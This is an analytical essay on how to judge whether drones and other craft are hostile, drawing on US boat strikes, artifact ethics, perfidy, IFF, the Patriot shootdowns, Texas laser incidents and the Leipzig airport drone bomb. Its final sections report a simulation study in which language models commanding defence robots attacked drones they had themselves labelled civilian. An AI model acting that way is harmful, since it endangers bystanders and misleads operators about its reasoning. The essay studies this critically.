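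The main factual question is whether the United States carried out the attack. Rios, in *Ecuadorian fishermen sue US over mysterious boat strike*, notes that the Defense Department has denied involvement and that the attack isn't among those the US has acknowledged. The fishermen's lawyer, Daniel Kovalik, says he can prove that at least one of the drones was American. Human Rights Watch found a good deal of support for the men's story. According to IBTimes UK's *Ecuadorian Fishermen Sue US for $5 Million Over Alleged Drone Strike* (2026), satellite evidence showed a fire near the boat's last known position, and a forensic expert judged one man's account consistent with his injuries. But the group couldn't determine who had launched the drones or whose ship had picked up the survivors. Somebody probably attacked the fishermen, and the uniforms they describe point to the United States, but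 no court has yet tested that evidence.

Kovalik, who also represents Carranza's family, has argued that all the dead were innocent because everyone is innocent until proven guilty. This argument is about the burden of proof, not what the men were doing, and it holds if the strikes are law enforcement. In a war, soldiers don't need a conviction before they shoot at a combatant, so the argument won't persuade anyone who believes there is a war. Article 50 gives Kovalik a better argument, because even in a war the attacker has to resolve doubts about a person's status.

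### Boarding the boat instead

The older way of dealing with a suspected drug boat is to stop it. A Coast Guard cutter or helicopter orders the crew to halt and, if they don't, a marksman may shoot out the engines. Officers board the boat, search it, test what they find, and arrest the crew if the tests show drugs. Prosecutors then have to name the defendants and show the evidence to a court, and a defence lawyer can have the seized packages tested again.

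Boarding boats also shows how often suspicion is wrong. Paul told the Senate hearing that, on the Coast Guard's figures, about one in four of the boats it stops has no drugs. That makes suspicion right about 75% of the time, well short of the 90% threshold. If the intelligence behind the 73 strikes was no better, about 18 of the boats had no drugs aboard. It may well be better, because the military can select boats more carefully than a patrol that stops any boat that looks suspicious. Some crews also throw their cargo overboard before the officers arrive, so not all of the empty boats were innocent. But outsiders can debate the Coast Guard's error rate only because it searched the boats, and there is no comparable rate for the strikes.

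The option of boarding raises the threshold for striking, which was calculated as if the only alternative were to do nothing. Suppose again that a wrongful strike is a loss of 9 and wrongful restraint a loss of 1, and that boarding always reveals the truth, at a loss of 0.1 in time, fuel and danger to the officers. Striking then makes sense only if its expected loss, (1 − *p*) × 9, is below 0.1, so *p* has to exceed about 99%. A crew that is 95% sure should strike if the only alternative is to let the boat go, but should board the boat if it can.

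Boarding is sometimes difficult or dangerous, because fast boats can outrun a cutter, the nearest cutter may be a day away, and an armed crew may shoot. A commander might reasonably assign boarding a penalty far above 0.1 in some cases. Such a high figure is harder to believe for the boat in the October 14 video, which wasn't moving and was in a sea full of American warships. The aircrew over West Mosul didn't have the option of an inspection, since nobody could send an officer into Islamic State territory to open the boot of a car.

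## What makes an artifact benign or malign

If an officer searching a car finds a bomb, he knows it is malign. But if he finds a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, he still has to ask who owns it and what they want it for, because a farmer, a smuggler and a bomber could all have bought the same model.

### Four senses of the words

People who call a device benign or malign may be referring to what its designers made it for, what people use it for, what it is disposed to do, or how it affects the people around it. These often agree, but a device can be benign in one sense and malign in another.

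Suppose a company designs a quadcopter to photograph crops. A farmer flies it over his wheat to look for dry patches. A smuggler hangs a packet of drugs under the same model and flies it over a prison wall. A soldier adds a release mechanism to another and uses it to drop a grenade on somebody. The company's purpose is the same in all three cases, but the uses differ.

A disposition is what a thing would do under the right conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Once the soldier has loaded the grenade, his drone is ready to bomb someone, even if it sits in its case for a month. The farmer's drone could also have a dangerous disposition. If it loses its radio signal, perhaps it flies straight home at a height of ten metres, which is harmless until somebody builds a footbridge across the route. A drone's effects can also differ from its disposition. A farmer near Kherson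 could send a whole village running for shelter with a drone that carries only a camera. A bomber's drone that flies too high to be noticed frightens nobody until it drops something.

The working definition of "malign" is "disposed to cause serious wrongful harm". It centres on disposition because an observer mainly needs to know what will happen next. Design and use matter because they can cause such a disposition. The crop drone alone will go wherever anyone sends it, but the drone and the soldier together are disposed to bomb people. Someone who calls a drone overhead malign usually means the drone together with whoever controls it.

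In real cases too, people have used artifacts for purposes they weren't designed for. In 2016, police in Dallas put explosives on a bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill a man who had shot five officers. In The Good Robot's podcast interview *What Makes a Drone “Good”?*, Beryl Pong, who leads Cambridge's Centre for Drones and Culture, says that the US border agency flew a Predator, a military drone, over protests in Minneapolis in 2020, and that people have converted cheap camera drones for the war in Ukraine.

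### Whether only users can be good or bad

Cases like these can suggest that a device itself is never good or bad, a view philosophers call the neutrality thesis. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes a version attributed to Noam Chomsky, that a hammer doesn't care whether somebody uses it to build a house or crush a skull. In its strong form, the thesis claims that artifacts cannot embody moral values. One counterexample would refute that claim, so a critic can accept that hammers are neutral and still reject the thesis.

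Pitt (2014), in *Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill*, defends the thesis at length. As Heyndels reconstructs it, the argument is:

1. If an artifact embodied a moral value, we could find that value by investigating the artifact.
2. We can't find moral values in artifacts.
3. So artifacts don't embody moral values.

To support the second premise, Pitt says that when he looks at roads and bridges he sees bricks, stones and pavement. He asks whether the values have colours and how much they weigh.

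Bridges are a standard example because of "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), an article by the political theorist Langdon Winner. Winner claimed that the planner Robert Moses ordered low bridges over the parkways on Long Island so that buses couldn't get under them. This kept out poor and Black New Yorkers, who were less likely to own cars. If Winner was right, the bridges went on excluding people long after Moses gave the order, whatever the drivers on the road wanted. Later writers disputed the evidence about Moses's motives. But Winner had other examples, including the atomic bomb, which he thought requires a strict chain of command whatever the politics of the country that owns it.

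Pitt's critics reply that he looked for the wrong kind of property. *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts*, which sets out the philosophers Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers's research programme, argues that an artifact is both a physical structure and a thing with a function. Physics has no concept of function. A crashed drone obeys the laws of physics just as a flying one does, so a list of its weights and colours wouldn't show that it was broken. It counts as broken only because it has a purpose. In *Technical Artefacts*, Kroes concludes that this dual nature gives artifacts inherent moral significance.

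Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, think a description of an artifact should start with its *use plans* rather than its function. A use plan is roughly a series of steps for reaching a goal with the object. The farmer's plan is to mark out the field, fly the quadcopter over it in parallel lines and check the photographs, while the soldier's is to load a grenade, find a person and hover above him. The same quadcopter can be used in both plans, which explains how one object can serve such different purposes with hardly any change to its structure.

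Heyndels uses the idea of function to reject Pitt's second premise. Researchers can find out what an artifact is for by studying documents, designers and users. They can establish that the Dutch built sea dikes to protect people from floods, that spikes on a city bench are meant to stop homeless people from sleeping on it, and that the Nazis built gas chambers for murder. Each of these artifacts has mostly been used for its original purpose, and Heyndels thinks that is enough to say that it embodies a value. That value can change if most people start using the artifact differently.

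This seems right about gas chambers, but it is less helpful for judging a particular drone, because "most of its uses" usually describes a type of object. If nearly all quadcopters of some model photograph crops, the model may be benign in Heyndels's sense, but a particular one may still be carrying a grenade.

Wolfendale raises another objection in *Technology as Terrorism*, arguing that armed drones look like neutral tools only to those who use them. An operator sees a device that he can aim at one man and not another, but everyone below hears the same engine and doesn't know whom he has chosen. She cites an interviewer's account of a man in Pakistan who saw 10 or 15 drones a day and couldn't sleep because he was worried about his family. Such fear doesn't depend on the operator's intentions, and someone who studies only operators will miss it.

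She then calls the US drone programme a form of terrorism. Following the philosopher David Rodin, she defines terrorism partly as the use of force against people it should not be used against. Bombing people is a use of force, but watching them isn't obviously one. Her conclusion also concerns only one country's programme, and she sets aside hypothetical conditions in which drone use might not be terroristic. A defender of neutrality could therefore agree with much of what she says and blame the programme instead of the aircraft.

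That is also the best general reply to the critics. Low bridges stop buses, guns make shootings easier, and hovering drones frighten people, but these causal facts become moral facts only because of what people wanted, did or neglected to do. On this view, "the bridge is racist" means "Moses was racist", and the second wording is better because it names the person responsible.

Heyndels partly agrees. He thinks the values in artifacts come from people, and that people are the ones to hold responsible, but he worries that developers can use the neutrality thesis to avoid that responsibility. So the two sides mostly agree about whom to blame, and some of their remaining disagreement is about which words to use.

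An observer usually doesn't need to assign blame, though. Someone at the edge of a minefield is in danger whoever was at fault, because mines can still explode years after the soldier who laid them has died.

### Can an observer know?

A sceptic could accept all four senses and still deny that an observer can ever tell a benign device from a malign one. The argument goes like this:

1. Whether a device is malign depends on how somebody will use it.
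2. That use lies in the future, and the plan for it is in someone else's mind.
3. An observer sees only the device's present features.
4. So an observer can't know whether the device is malign.

The first premise is too strong. An anti-personnel mine explodes under whoever steps on it, without anyone making a further decision. A drone with a built-in warhead has hardly any harmless uses. But a weapon's design is better evidence that it is dangerous than that it is malign. If the drone is flying towards an enemy tank, the harm it causes may be lawful. The premise is roughly true of general-purpose objects like quadcopters, and true of many weapons when the question is whether the harm would be *wrongful*.

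The second premise is true of the next use, but people leave evidence of their plans when they buy parts, practise and make modifications. A release mechanism under a quadcopter shows that the owner wants to drop something, though anglers drop bait this way and lifeguards drop floats. Heyndels points out that historians work out what designers intended from documents and other sources, and that denying they can do so would mean denying the legitimacy of their discipline. But historians have had decades to study Moses's bridges, and his motives are still in dispute. A person under a drone may have only a few seconds, which is often too little time to work out an intention that could be known in principle.

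The third premise is false, because observers also see the setting. A quadcopter flying in parallel lines over a vineyard fits the farmer's use plan, while the same machine over a prison yard at two in the morning fits the smuggler's. Suppose a packet hanging under a drone is ten times as likely on a hostile flight as on a harmless one. Over farmland where one flight in a thousand is hostile, seeing the packet raises the probability of hostility to about 1%. In a front-line city where half the flights are hostile, it raises the probability to about 91%.

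The sceptic also assumes, without saying so, that people can't know something if they could be wrong about it. By that standard, nobody knows that a neighbour will use her bread knife on bread tomorrow, so the problem isn't specific to drones. Most philosophers accept that people can know things on evidence that falls short of proof.

A more careful sceptic could drop the demand for certainty and ask whether the observer would have held the same belief if the facts were different, as with Devitt's faked data feed. A bomber could also fly in parallel lines over a vineyard. A worker who sees the drone and thinks it harmless may be right to be 99.9% sure and still not *know* it is, because he would have thought the same about the bomber.

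Even if the sceptic is right that the worker can't know whether the drone is benign, that changes little about what the worker should do. To decide whether to run for cover, the worker only needs to estimate how likely an attack is and how bad each mistake would be. But the sceptic is right that the evidence has a real weakness, because someone who knows which features reassure people can copy them. The better the copy, the weaker those features are as evidence that a drone is benign.

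### The plane that looked civilian

The aircraft that carried out the first American boat strike, on September 2, 2025, reportedly had such features. Savage, Schmitt and colleagues report in *US attacked narco-boat with aircraft that looked like a civilian plane* that it had no military markings, wasn't the usual military grey, and carried its munitions inside the fuselage. Officials who had seen or heard about the surveillance video said it flew low enough for the people on the boat to see it. The boat turned back towards Venezuela, and the strikes then killed all 11 people aboard.

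The Washington Post's *U.S. plane used in boat strike was made to look like civilian aircraft* (2026) reports that the aircraft was a crewed plane, not a drone, and belonged to an Air Force fleet with civilian paint schemes for situations where grey would be a disadvantage. One official said that it already had this paint before the operation. Its transponder, a radio device that broadcasts an aircraft's identity, was sending a military tail number. Anyone with the right receiver could have identified it as military, but the people on the boat could probably judge it only by sight.

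The disguise may also have affected what happened after the first explosion. Two survivors climbed onto the wreckage, waved their arms and looked up. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the strike, told lawmakers that he had looked for signs of surrender and did not interpret the waving as one. But the men may not have known a missile had hit them. If they thought there had been an accident and the plane was civilian, they would have waved for help, and it wouldn't have occurred to them to surrender.

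The law of war allows a good deal of deception, including camouflage and decoys. But it prohibits killing or wounding an enemy by *perfidy*, which means leading him to believe that the law protects you, or protects him from you, with the intent to betray that belief. Lieber Institute's *Israeli Hostage Rescue Mission and Perfidy* lists the examples in Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, which include misusing a flag of truce, pretending to be wounded and pretending to be a civilian. The rule protects real civilians, because if attackers often pose as civilians, a frightened soldier has reason to shoot at anyone who looks like one.

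Experts disagree about whether the strike was perfidy. Steven Lepper, formerly a senior Air Force lawyer, told Savage and colleagues that it was a war crime under the rules of armed conflict if the paint hid the plane's military nature and the plane came close enough for the crew to see it. Todd Huntley, a former Navy lawyer, thinks the military could lawfully arm such a plane for self-defence during a hostage rescue, but could not lawfully rely on its civilian look to launch an attack. The Pentagon answered that its aircraft go through legal review before use, but this does not address Huntley's objection to how the plane was used.

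*Perfidious planes?* (2026), a post on Duke University's Lawfire blog, argues that the critics have ignored intent. A pilot who wanted to pass as a civilian would hardly broadcast a military identity when smugglers have begun to buy scanners. The post also cites an earlier *New York Times* article in which a source said the people on the boat had spotted a military aircraft following them. If so, the paint didn't fool them. Mistaking the plane for one of the traffickers' own wouldn't count as perfidy either, because the law wouldn't necessarily protect such a plane.

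An article in Just Security reaches the same conclusion about perfidy, though it considers the strike plainly unlawful on other grounds. Its main reason is that the rule applies only in armed conflict, and there was none. Even if there had been, the authors doubt that American forces meant to trick the crew, because those forces could easily have destroyed the boat without a disguise. The article adds that the rule arguably doesn't cover an attack aimed at the boat and its cargo instead of the people. This argument looks weak, since the *Post* had reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth approved an operation to kill the passengers as well as sink the boat.

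The authors think a more relevant rule is that only military aircraft may attack in a war between states, and most countries' manuals require those aircraft to carry military markings. Whether that rule also covers wars against armed groups is unsettled. If it does, the strike broke it under the administration's own theory that it is at war with the cartels. Human Rights Watch's *New Questions on September US Boat Strike* (2026) calls the strikes extrajudicial executions and says the disguise would be a further failure even if there were a war.

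Perfidy would be hard to prove from public information, because nobody outside the operation knows why the commanders chose that plane. The transponder is some evidence against an intent to deceive, but a crew might leave it on to follow normal procedure. The boat's turn shows that the people aboard were alarmed, but any strange plane flying low might have alarmed them.

Whether or not it is legal, a disguise like this works because nearly all planes that look civilian are harmless. Each attack from a disguised plane makes a civilian appearance slightly weaker evidence of safety, which may endanger people in real civilian planes. The military has since switched to recognisable military aircraft, including Reapers, for the boat strikes.

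### Harm that nobody intended

People looking for a disguised enemy can overlook devices that are dangerous even though nobody intended harm. Heyndels discusses a Hewlett-Packard camera that became controversial in 2009 because it tracked a white woman's face as she moved but not a Black man's. Presumably nobody at the company wanted this. He argues that such a product can still conflict with the value of fairness, and that its makers may be to blame for their ignorance if they should have checked.

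The fault was insulting on a computer, but in a drone that relies on its camera to avoid people, it could injure someone. Even if the designers, the owner and the operator all meant well, the drone would still be disposed to fly into people its camera didn't recognise. An AI agent can likewise do damage while carrying out a task that somebody gave it for a harmless reason.

Not all such harm is wrongful. If a bird knocks a carefully maintained drone onto a cyclist, that is bad luck. If the manufacturer knew that the camera missed some people and sold the drone anyway, the harm is wrongful although nobody wanted it, and the drone is malign by the working definition. The same goes for people and machines working together. The inspector general found that everyone involved in the Kabul strike, which killed ten people, had believed Zemari Ahmadi was a threat.

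An observer who asks only whether the operator is hostile will therefore overlook accidents, which may be the greater danger in peacetime. Suppose that one drone flight in a million over a city is an attack and one in 10,000 ends in a crash. A pedestrian is then a hundred times as likely to be under a failing drone as under a hostile one. An attack would probably do more damage, but the pedestrian has good reason to step aside even if she knows the pilot means no harm.

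## Telling whether an unknown drone is hostile

A guard who spots an unknown drone at an airport or army base has to decide whether to report it, jam its radio link or shoot it down. The guard often has only a minute or two to decide, and each sensor provides only part of the information needed.

### What the sensors can show

Radar is good at detection. It sends out radio pulses and uses the echoes to work out an object's position, speed and rough size. A small quadcopter returns about as strong an echo as a large bird, so a radar sensitive enough to detect one will also detect many gulls. Some radars check for the flicker that spinning rotors add to an echo, which a gliding bird or a balloon doesn't produce. A drone behind a building returns no echo. Decoys can also fool radar. Russia sends cheap ones into Ukraine with reflectors that make them look like bigger attack drones.

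Radio receivers can help with classification and sometimes with identification. Most shop-bought drones exchange signals with a controller and send back video. A receiver can often recognise the manufacturer from the signal's format, and several receivers together can locate the pilot. The pilot's location may be the most useful thing to know, because a police officer can then ask the pilot what they are doing. But a drone following a stored route doesn't need to transmit anything, and both armies in Ukraine fly drones that trail an optical fibre instead of using radio. An ordinary camera drone also sends the same kind of signal whether its pilot is a hobbyist or an attacker.

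The United States also requires most drones to broadcast their identity through a system called Remote ID. The drone transmits a serial number or session code, its own position and the position of its controller, and officials can look up the registered owner. Like a number plate, the broadcast can be faked. It carries no cryptographic proof, so someone with a cheap transmitter can copy another drone's identity or invent a drone that doesn't exist. The smallest recreational drones are exempt, and some owners ignore the rule or haven't heard of it, so a missing broadcast is only mildly suspicious.

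A camera can show a grenade under a drone but not the contents of a closed parcel, and at a few hundred metres a small drone may be only a dot. The flight path is most useful for ruling out objects that aren't drones. For example, an object that drifts at exactly the speed and direction of the wind is probably a balloon. It is harder to tell harmless drones from hostile ones by their flight paths, because someone planning an attack and someone inspecting a roof may both circle a building slowly, and an attacker can fly an innocent-looking route until the last few seconds.

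The guard can also check whether anyone has permission to fly there. A match in the records shows that somebody authorised a flight at that place and time, although the drone may not be the authorised one. If there is no match, the pilot may be hostile or may have forgotten to ask for permission, or another government agency may not have told the guard's agency about its flight.

These signs often share a cause, as Ahmadi's bags and winding route in Kabul did. A drone may have no Remote ID, an unfamiliar radio signal, an odd shape and no flight permission, all because a student built it at home.

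### Identification friend or foe

Armed forces have tried since the Second World War to solve part of this problem by having their aircraft identify themselves. *Identification friend or foe* (IFF) is a coded radio question and answer. In its modern military form it works roughly like this:

1. Radar finds an object, and an interrogator on the ground or in another aircraft sends it a coded challenge.
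2. A transponder on a friendly aircraft checks the challenge against a secret key that the armed forces change regularly.
3. If the challenge is valid, the transponder works out the correct reply and transmits it.
4. The interrogator checks the reply and matches its direction and timing to the object on the radar.
5. After enough correct replies, the operator's screen marks the object as a friend. Without them, it remains unknown.

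A correct reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy without the key can hardly produce one. He could still capture a working transponder. Silence is much weaker evidence that the aircraft is hostile, so IFF can identify friends but not foes. The transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with an expired key, the aircraft's wing may block the antenna, or the interrogator may be at fault. Airliners don't have the military key, and most small drones carry no transponder.

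Suppose friends fail to answer 5% of the time, while neutrals and enemies never answer. An enemy is then 20 times as likely as a friend to be silent (100% divided by 5%). But enemies and neutrals are equally likely to be silent, so silence doesn't help tell them apart.

| | In the sky | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | 900 | 45 |
| Neutrals | 90 | 90 |
| Enemies | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 145 |

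In this example, silence raises the chance that an aircraft is an enemy from 1% to about 7%. An operator who fired at every silent aircraft would destroy ten enemies and 135 others. Civil transponders would help identify neutral aircraft, but their codes aren't secret, so an enemy can send them too.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that combines a radar, a control station and missiles. On March 23, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning from a mission. Both men aboard, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died.

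According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its board of inquiry, the Patriot's computer had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, not just the few that Iraq might have had. The Patriot crew sent an IFF challenge and got no answer. They believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they were working alone and couldn't easily check what they saw with other units. The board thought the Tornado's IFF had probably failed, possibly without warning its aircrew.

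Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's investigation found that the system had misidentified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. During those ten days, an American F-16 pilot's instruments indicated that a radar had locked onto him. He fired at it and hit a Patriot radar, but nobody was hurt.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It found that IFF had worked poorly and that training exercises had shown the problem before the war. It also criticised a largely automatic system whose operators had learned to trust the software. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,500 friendly flights to each missile. If 5% of those flights had failed to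 answer an IFF challenge, there would have been more than 200 unresponsive friendly flights for each missile. The board similarly argued that with so many chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone eventually.

### A balloon and a government drone

Two incidents in Texas in February 2026 show mistakes at different stages. In the earlier one, US Customs and Border Protection officers fired a military laser near Fort Bliss, an army base beside El Paso, at what they took for a Mexican cartel's drone. On the night of February 10, the Federal Aviation Administration closed the airspace around the city for what it said would be ten days, but reopened it within hours. Michigan Public's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) reports that medical evacuation flights had to divert to a city 45 miles away. The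 transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed a cartel drone and said "the threat has been neutralized", but an unnamed US official told NPR that the object now appeared to be a mylar party balloon.

Reports disagree about whether the laser hit anything. Two sources in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute* (2026) say it brought down an object, which one of them calls a balloon. Tom's Hardware, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, mentions an analysis of debris. But Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) states that the laser did not hit a target. The balloon story seems most likely, since several news organisations heard it from people close to the events and debris would be hard to explain otherwise. Still, the sources are mostly anonymous, some may be the same people, and the government hasn't published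 the debris analysis or any evidence of a cartel drone.

Nobody has published what the operators saw, either. A mylar balloon has a thin metal coating that reflects radar well. Like a drone whose owner wants to hide it, the balloon sends no radio signal and broadcasts no identity. An operator who expects smugglers could easily mistake that silence for concealment. The lack of rotor flicker and a path that followed the wind would have been better clues.

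On February 26, the military used a laser to destroy a CBP drone near Fort Hancock, about 55 miles southeast of El Paso. Flying's *Pentagon Anti-Drone Laser Prompts 2nd Texas Airspace Closure* cites a preliminary internal report, described to *The New York Times* by an unnamed Pentagon official, which found that CBP hadn't told the Pentagon about the flight. The troops therefore treated the drone as unknown. In a joint statement with CBP and the FAA, the Pentagon called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said it had been in military airspace, but didn't explain why it seemed threatening.

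The troops had detected and classified the drone correctly but were wrong about whose it was. Notification was serving as a crude form of IFF, and no notification had identified CBP's drone as friendly. Such failures should have been easy to foresee, because CBP patrols the border and its aircraft are among the most likely to be flying there.

Mark Ditlevson, a nominee for a senior Pentagon post, told senators that the law required the military to coordinate with the FAA before using such weapons, but not to get its approval. According to DroneXL (2026), Senator Jack Reed replied, "The coordination failed." In a March 13 letter, the Office of Senator Duckworth (2026) pointed out that the same law requires a joint assessment of the risk to the airspace, and asked three inspectors general to investigate both incidents together.

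No published inquiry seems to have settled what happened. In June, a congressman from New Mexico was still trying to make the Pentagon report on the El Paso closure (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report*). The Pentagon's inspector general began a related inquiry in April and narrowed it in June to how well the department's counter-drone systems work together. The announcement of DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS)* (2026) doesn't mention either incident, though better-connected systems might have prevented the one at Fort Hancock. The FAA has tested the lasers with the military and concluded that they don't increase the risk to the flying public, according to AVweb's *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%*. That conclusion doesn't address how reliably the operators choose their targets.

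The military resumed using the laser on August 25 and brought down three drones in the Rio Grande Valley in two days. US Northern Command called them hostile, while Mexico described them as commercial-style drones that smugglers use as lookouts (Corpi, 2026, *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border*). Both descriptions could be accurate, since a lookout's drone helps criminals and may be worth stopping even though it isn't about to hurt anyone.

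The U.S. laser weapon at the Mexican border destroyed 11 drones in its first ten days, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*. Officials say these and nearly 300 others stopped this year were linked to cartels, but they have given the public little way to check this. They also say drone activity there has fallen by about 75%, though they concede that cartels may have changed routes. This drop doesn't show that the targets were hostile, because hobbyists would avoid a laser too.

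Troops on the border can also jam a drone and send it back where it came from. The owner of a harmless drone loses little if it is jammed, so jamming makes sense at a much lower probability of hostility than destroying the drone does. The army objects that a jammed drone can return. A drone shot down with a laser can still be examined. In a test CBS News watched, the target lost its battery and damaged a propeller but was still identifiable.

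### The drone that nobody stopped

The attack at Leipzig/Halle airport in Germany in August 2026 shows that waiting to respond to an unknown drone can be risky. Michigan Public's *Drone with explosives found at German airport* (2026) reports that the airport closed both runways after someone saw a flying object shortly before midnight on August 4. An airport employee then found a drone with an explosive device near the south runway, and the police made it safe.

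The drone was next to a Ukrainian Antonov transport plane carrying ammunition. OSW's *Armed drone found at Leipzig Airport* (2026) cites German reports that the device contained PETN and Semtex, two powerful explosives, and probably failed because of a faulty detonator. Around the time it was found, a DHL cargo plane approaching the airport collided with what OSW describes as a second drone. The Jerusalem Post (2026) summarises German media reports that on August 14 investigators found another drone west of the airport with about 50 grams of suspected hexogen, a military explosive.

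Security cameras appear to have recorded the attack. MCAC's *Explosive drone at Leipzig airport*, citing the weekly *Die Zeit*, reports that the drone flew into the Antonov's wing at about 7:30 p.m. If that time is right, a bomb lay beside a plane full of ammunition for around four hours before anyone raised the alarm.

This false negative was a failure to detect the drone. No guard seems to have looked at it and judged it harmless. A stricter rule about which drones to shoot down wouldn't have helped, since nobody was tracking this one. A radar or an alert person watching the camera feed might have helped, but there would still have been little time to act, because a small drone can cross an airfield in under a minute.

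Once the police had the drone, its purpose was hardly in doubt, because it carried military explosives and had been flown into an ammunition plane. Investigators took longer to establish whose it was. They found DNA traces on the device, and media reports mentioned a possible link to a case from 2024. *Germany blames Russia for attempted terror attack in Leipzig* (Kelly and Young, 2026) reports that on September 2 the German foreign and interior ministers blamed Russia and presented some of their intelligence findings. Russia had an obvious reason to attack a shipment of arms for Ukraine, but a motive is weaker evidence than the physical traces, and no court has yet tested the attribution.

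### How often an unknown drone is hostile

Whether a guard should worry more about El Paso or Leipzig depends partly on how many unknown drones are hostile, and nobody has a good figure for that. The FAA says it receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, mainly from pilots and members of the public, but usually nobody can confirm what the witness saw. The total may count the same drone several times, and it misses drones that nobody notices. It also doesn't show how many of the drone operators meant harm.

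Border figures have the same gap, since they don't show how many of the drones belonged to cartels. Officials told Congress that sensors had detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in six months of 2024, or about 4,500 a month. The head of Northern Command estimated about 1,000 incursions a month that year. The figures probably differ because a drone can fly near a border without crossing it.

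On December 16, 2024, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, the FAA and the Pentagon issued a joint statement about the reported drone sightings over New Jersey. The FBI had received more than 5,000 tips, which had produced about 100 leads worth following. The agencies concluded that people had seen lawful commercial, hobby and police drones, as well as planes, helicopters and stars. They had found nothing they considered a danger to the public. In January 2025, the White House said the FAA had authorised many of the drones for research and other purposes.

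Even if the agencies were right that none of the sightings was hostile, some similar sightings elsewhere could still involve hostile drones. If a fraction *p* of cases is hostile, the chance of finding none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of finding none is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

With 5,000 cases, the limit is 0.06%. But the tips weren't independent, since hundreds of people may have reported the same planes, and the agencies can't have investigated each one thoroughly. Counting only the 100 leads gives a limit of 3%. If a guard sees something that is 20 times as likely from a hostile drone as from a harmless one, the probability of hostility by Bayes' rule is about 1% using the lower limit and 38% using the higher. The same evidence could justify a phone call at 1% and jamming at 38%, and the New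 Jersey data aren't enough to tell which limit is right.

The rate also varies widely from place to place. DW's *Germany* (2026) mentions hundreds of earlier drone alerts at German airports, none comparable to the Leipzig incident. A risk estimate based on that record would be low, which is probably reasonable for an average airport but much too low for a plane carrying ammunition to a country at war.

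### Giving the pictures to a language model

A guard watching several drones at once might want a computer to sort them. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, July 2026) tried this with three language models that can also interpret images: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three are small, cheap models that were already behind the best available when the paper appeared.

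The test was a simulated game in which a model commanded four robots defending an area. Between one and four unidentified objects approached. Each had a 70% chance of being a hostile drone, a 15% chance of being a civilian drone and a 15% chance of being a bird, and the program redrew the objects until at least one was hostile. The model received a picture of each object its robots had detected. Every three or five simulated seconds, it gave each robot a job, such as guarding the perimeter or attacking an object, and wrote a one-sentence reason. Each model played 80 games.

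The models sent a robot after a bird at most once in all 240 games. Civilian drones were much harder to distinguish from hostile drones, because both kinds were quadcopters. Gemini sent robots after civilian drones 134 times, more than either of the other models, although its side completed only about 15 captures and other interceptions, compared with about 100 for Claude's side.

The 134 must include several orders against the same drone, because with those probabilities 80 games would contain only about 25 civilian drones on average. It therefore isn't an error rate, and the paper doesn't report how often each model misjudged a civilian picture or called a hostile drone harmless. The test seems to have used only nine pictures, three of each kind, and the pictures didn't change with distance or viewing angle. Acharya and colleagues don't claim that the simulation represents real conditions.

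The written reasons are more informative than the totals. The paper shows what each model wrote about the same three pictures of civilian drones:

| Picture | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A white quadcopter with a camera | Called it hostile and attacked | Attacked because it was close | Called it civilian and tried to capture it for points |
| A red and white quadcopter | Noted its civilian markings, then attacked to "resolve the ambiguity" | Attacked a "quadcopter-like threat" | Called it hostile from its appearance |
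| A white quadcopter with propeller guards | Called it harmless and sent two robots to capture it | Attacked because it was close | Called it hostile, citing the propeller guards |

Some of these are errors of classification. Propeller guards protect people and furniture from the blades, so they are, if anything, a sign of a civilian drone. In other cases the model labeled the drone correctly but gave the wrong order. Claude and Gemini each described a drone as civilian and sent robots after it in the same sentence. Better image recognition wouldn't fix that, and a test that scored only the labels would miss it. The sentences may not reflect how the models arrived at their orders, but an operator who read them would have seen that something was wrong.

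The set-up encouraged suspicion. The models were told that most objects were hostile, and on average about 86% of the quadcopters were. The only penalty for attacking a civilian drone was some of a robot's time. Under those conditions, attacking a doubtful quadcopter is often the right move, but an operator who did the same in New Jersey would repeatedly shoot at hobbyists' drones. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how these models would behave if they were told that most drones were harmless and that shooting one down could injure someone. They might not adjust correctly, so this would need to be tested.

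### Asking about permission instead

In January 2026, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, announced guidance for protecting military sites in the United States. The guidance allows commanders to treat unauthorised surveillance of a designated facility as a threat in itself, consider the circumstances as a whole, and act beyond the facility's fence. DefenseScoop's *Senators criticize agencies over dual counter-drone incidents in Texas* (2026) lists base commanders' wider powers among several Pentagon steps to spread counter-drone weapons.

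Under the guidance, a commander dealing with these flights has to establish only that the drone is watching his base and that nobody authorised it. He no longer has to work out the operator's intent, such as whether the person filming is a spy, a journalist or a hobbyist.

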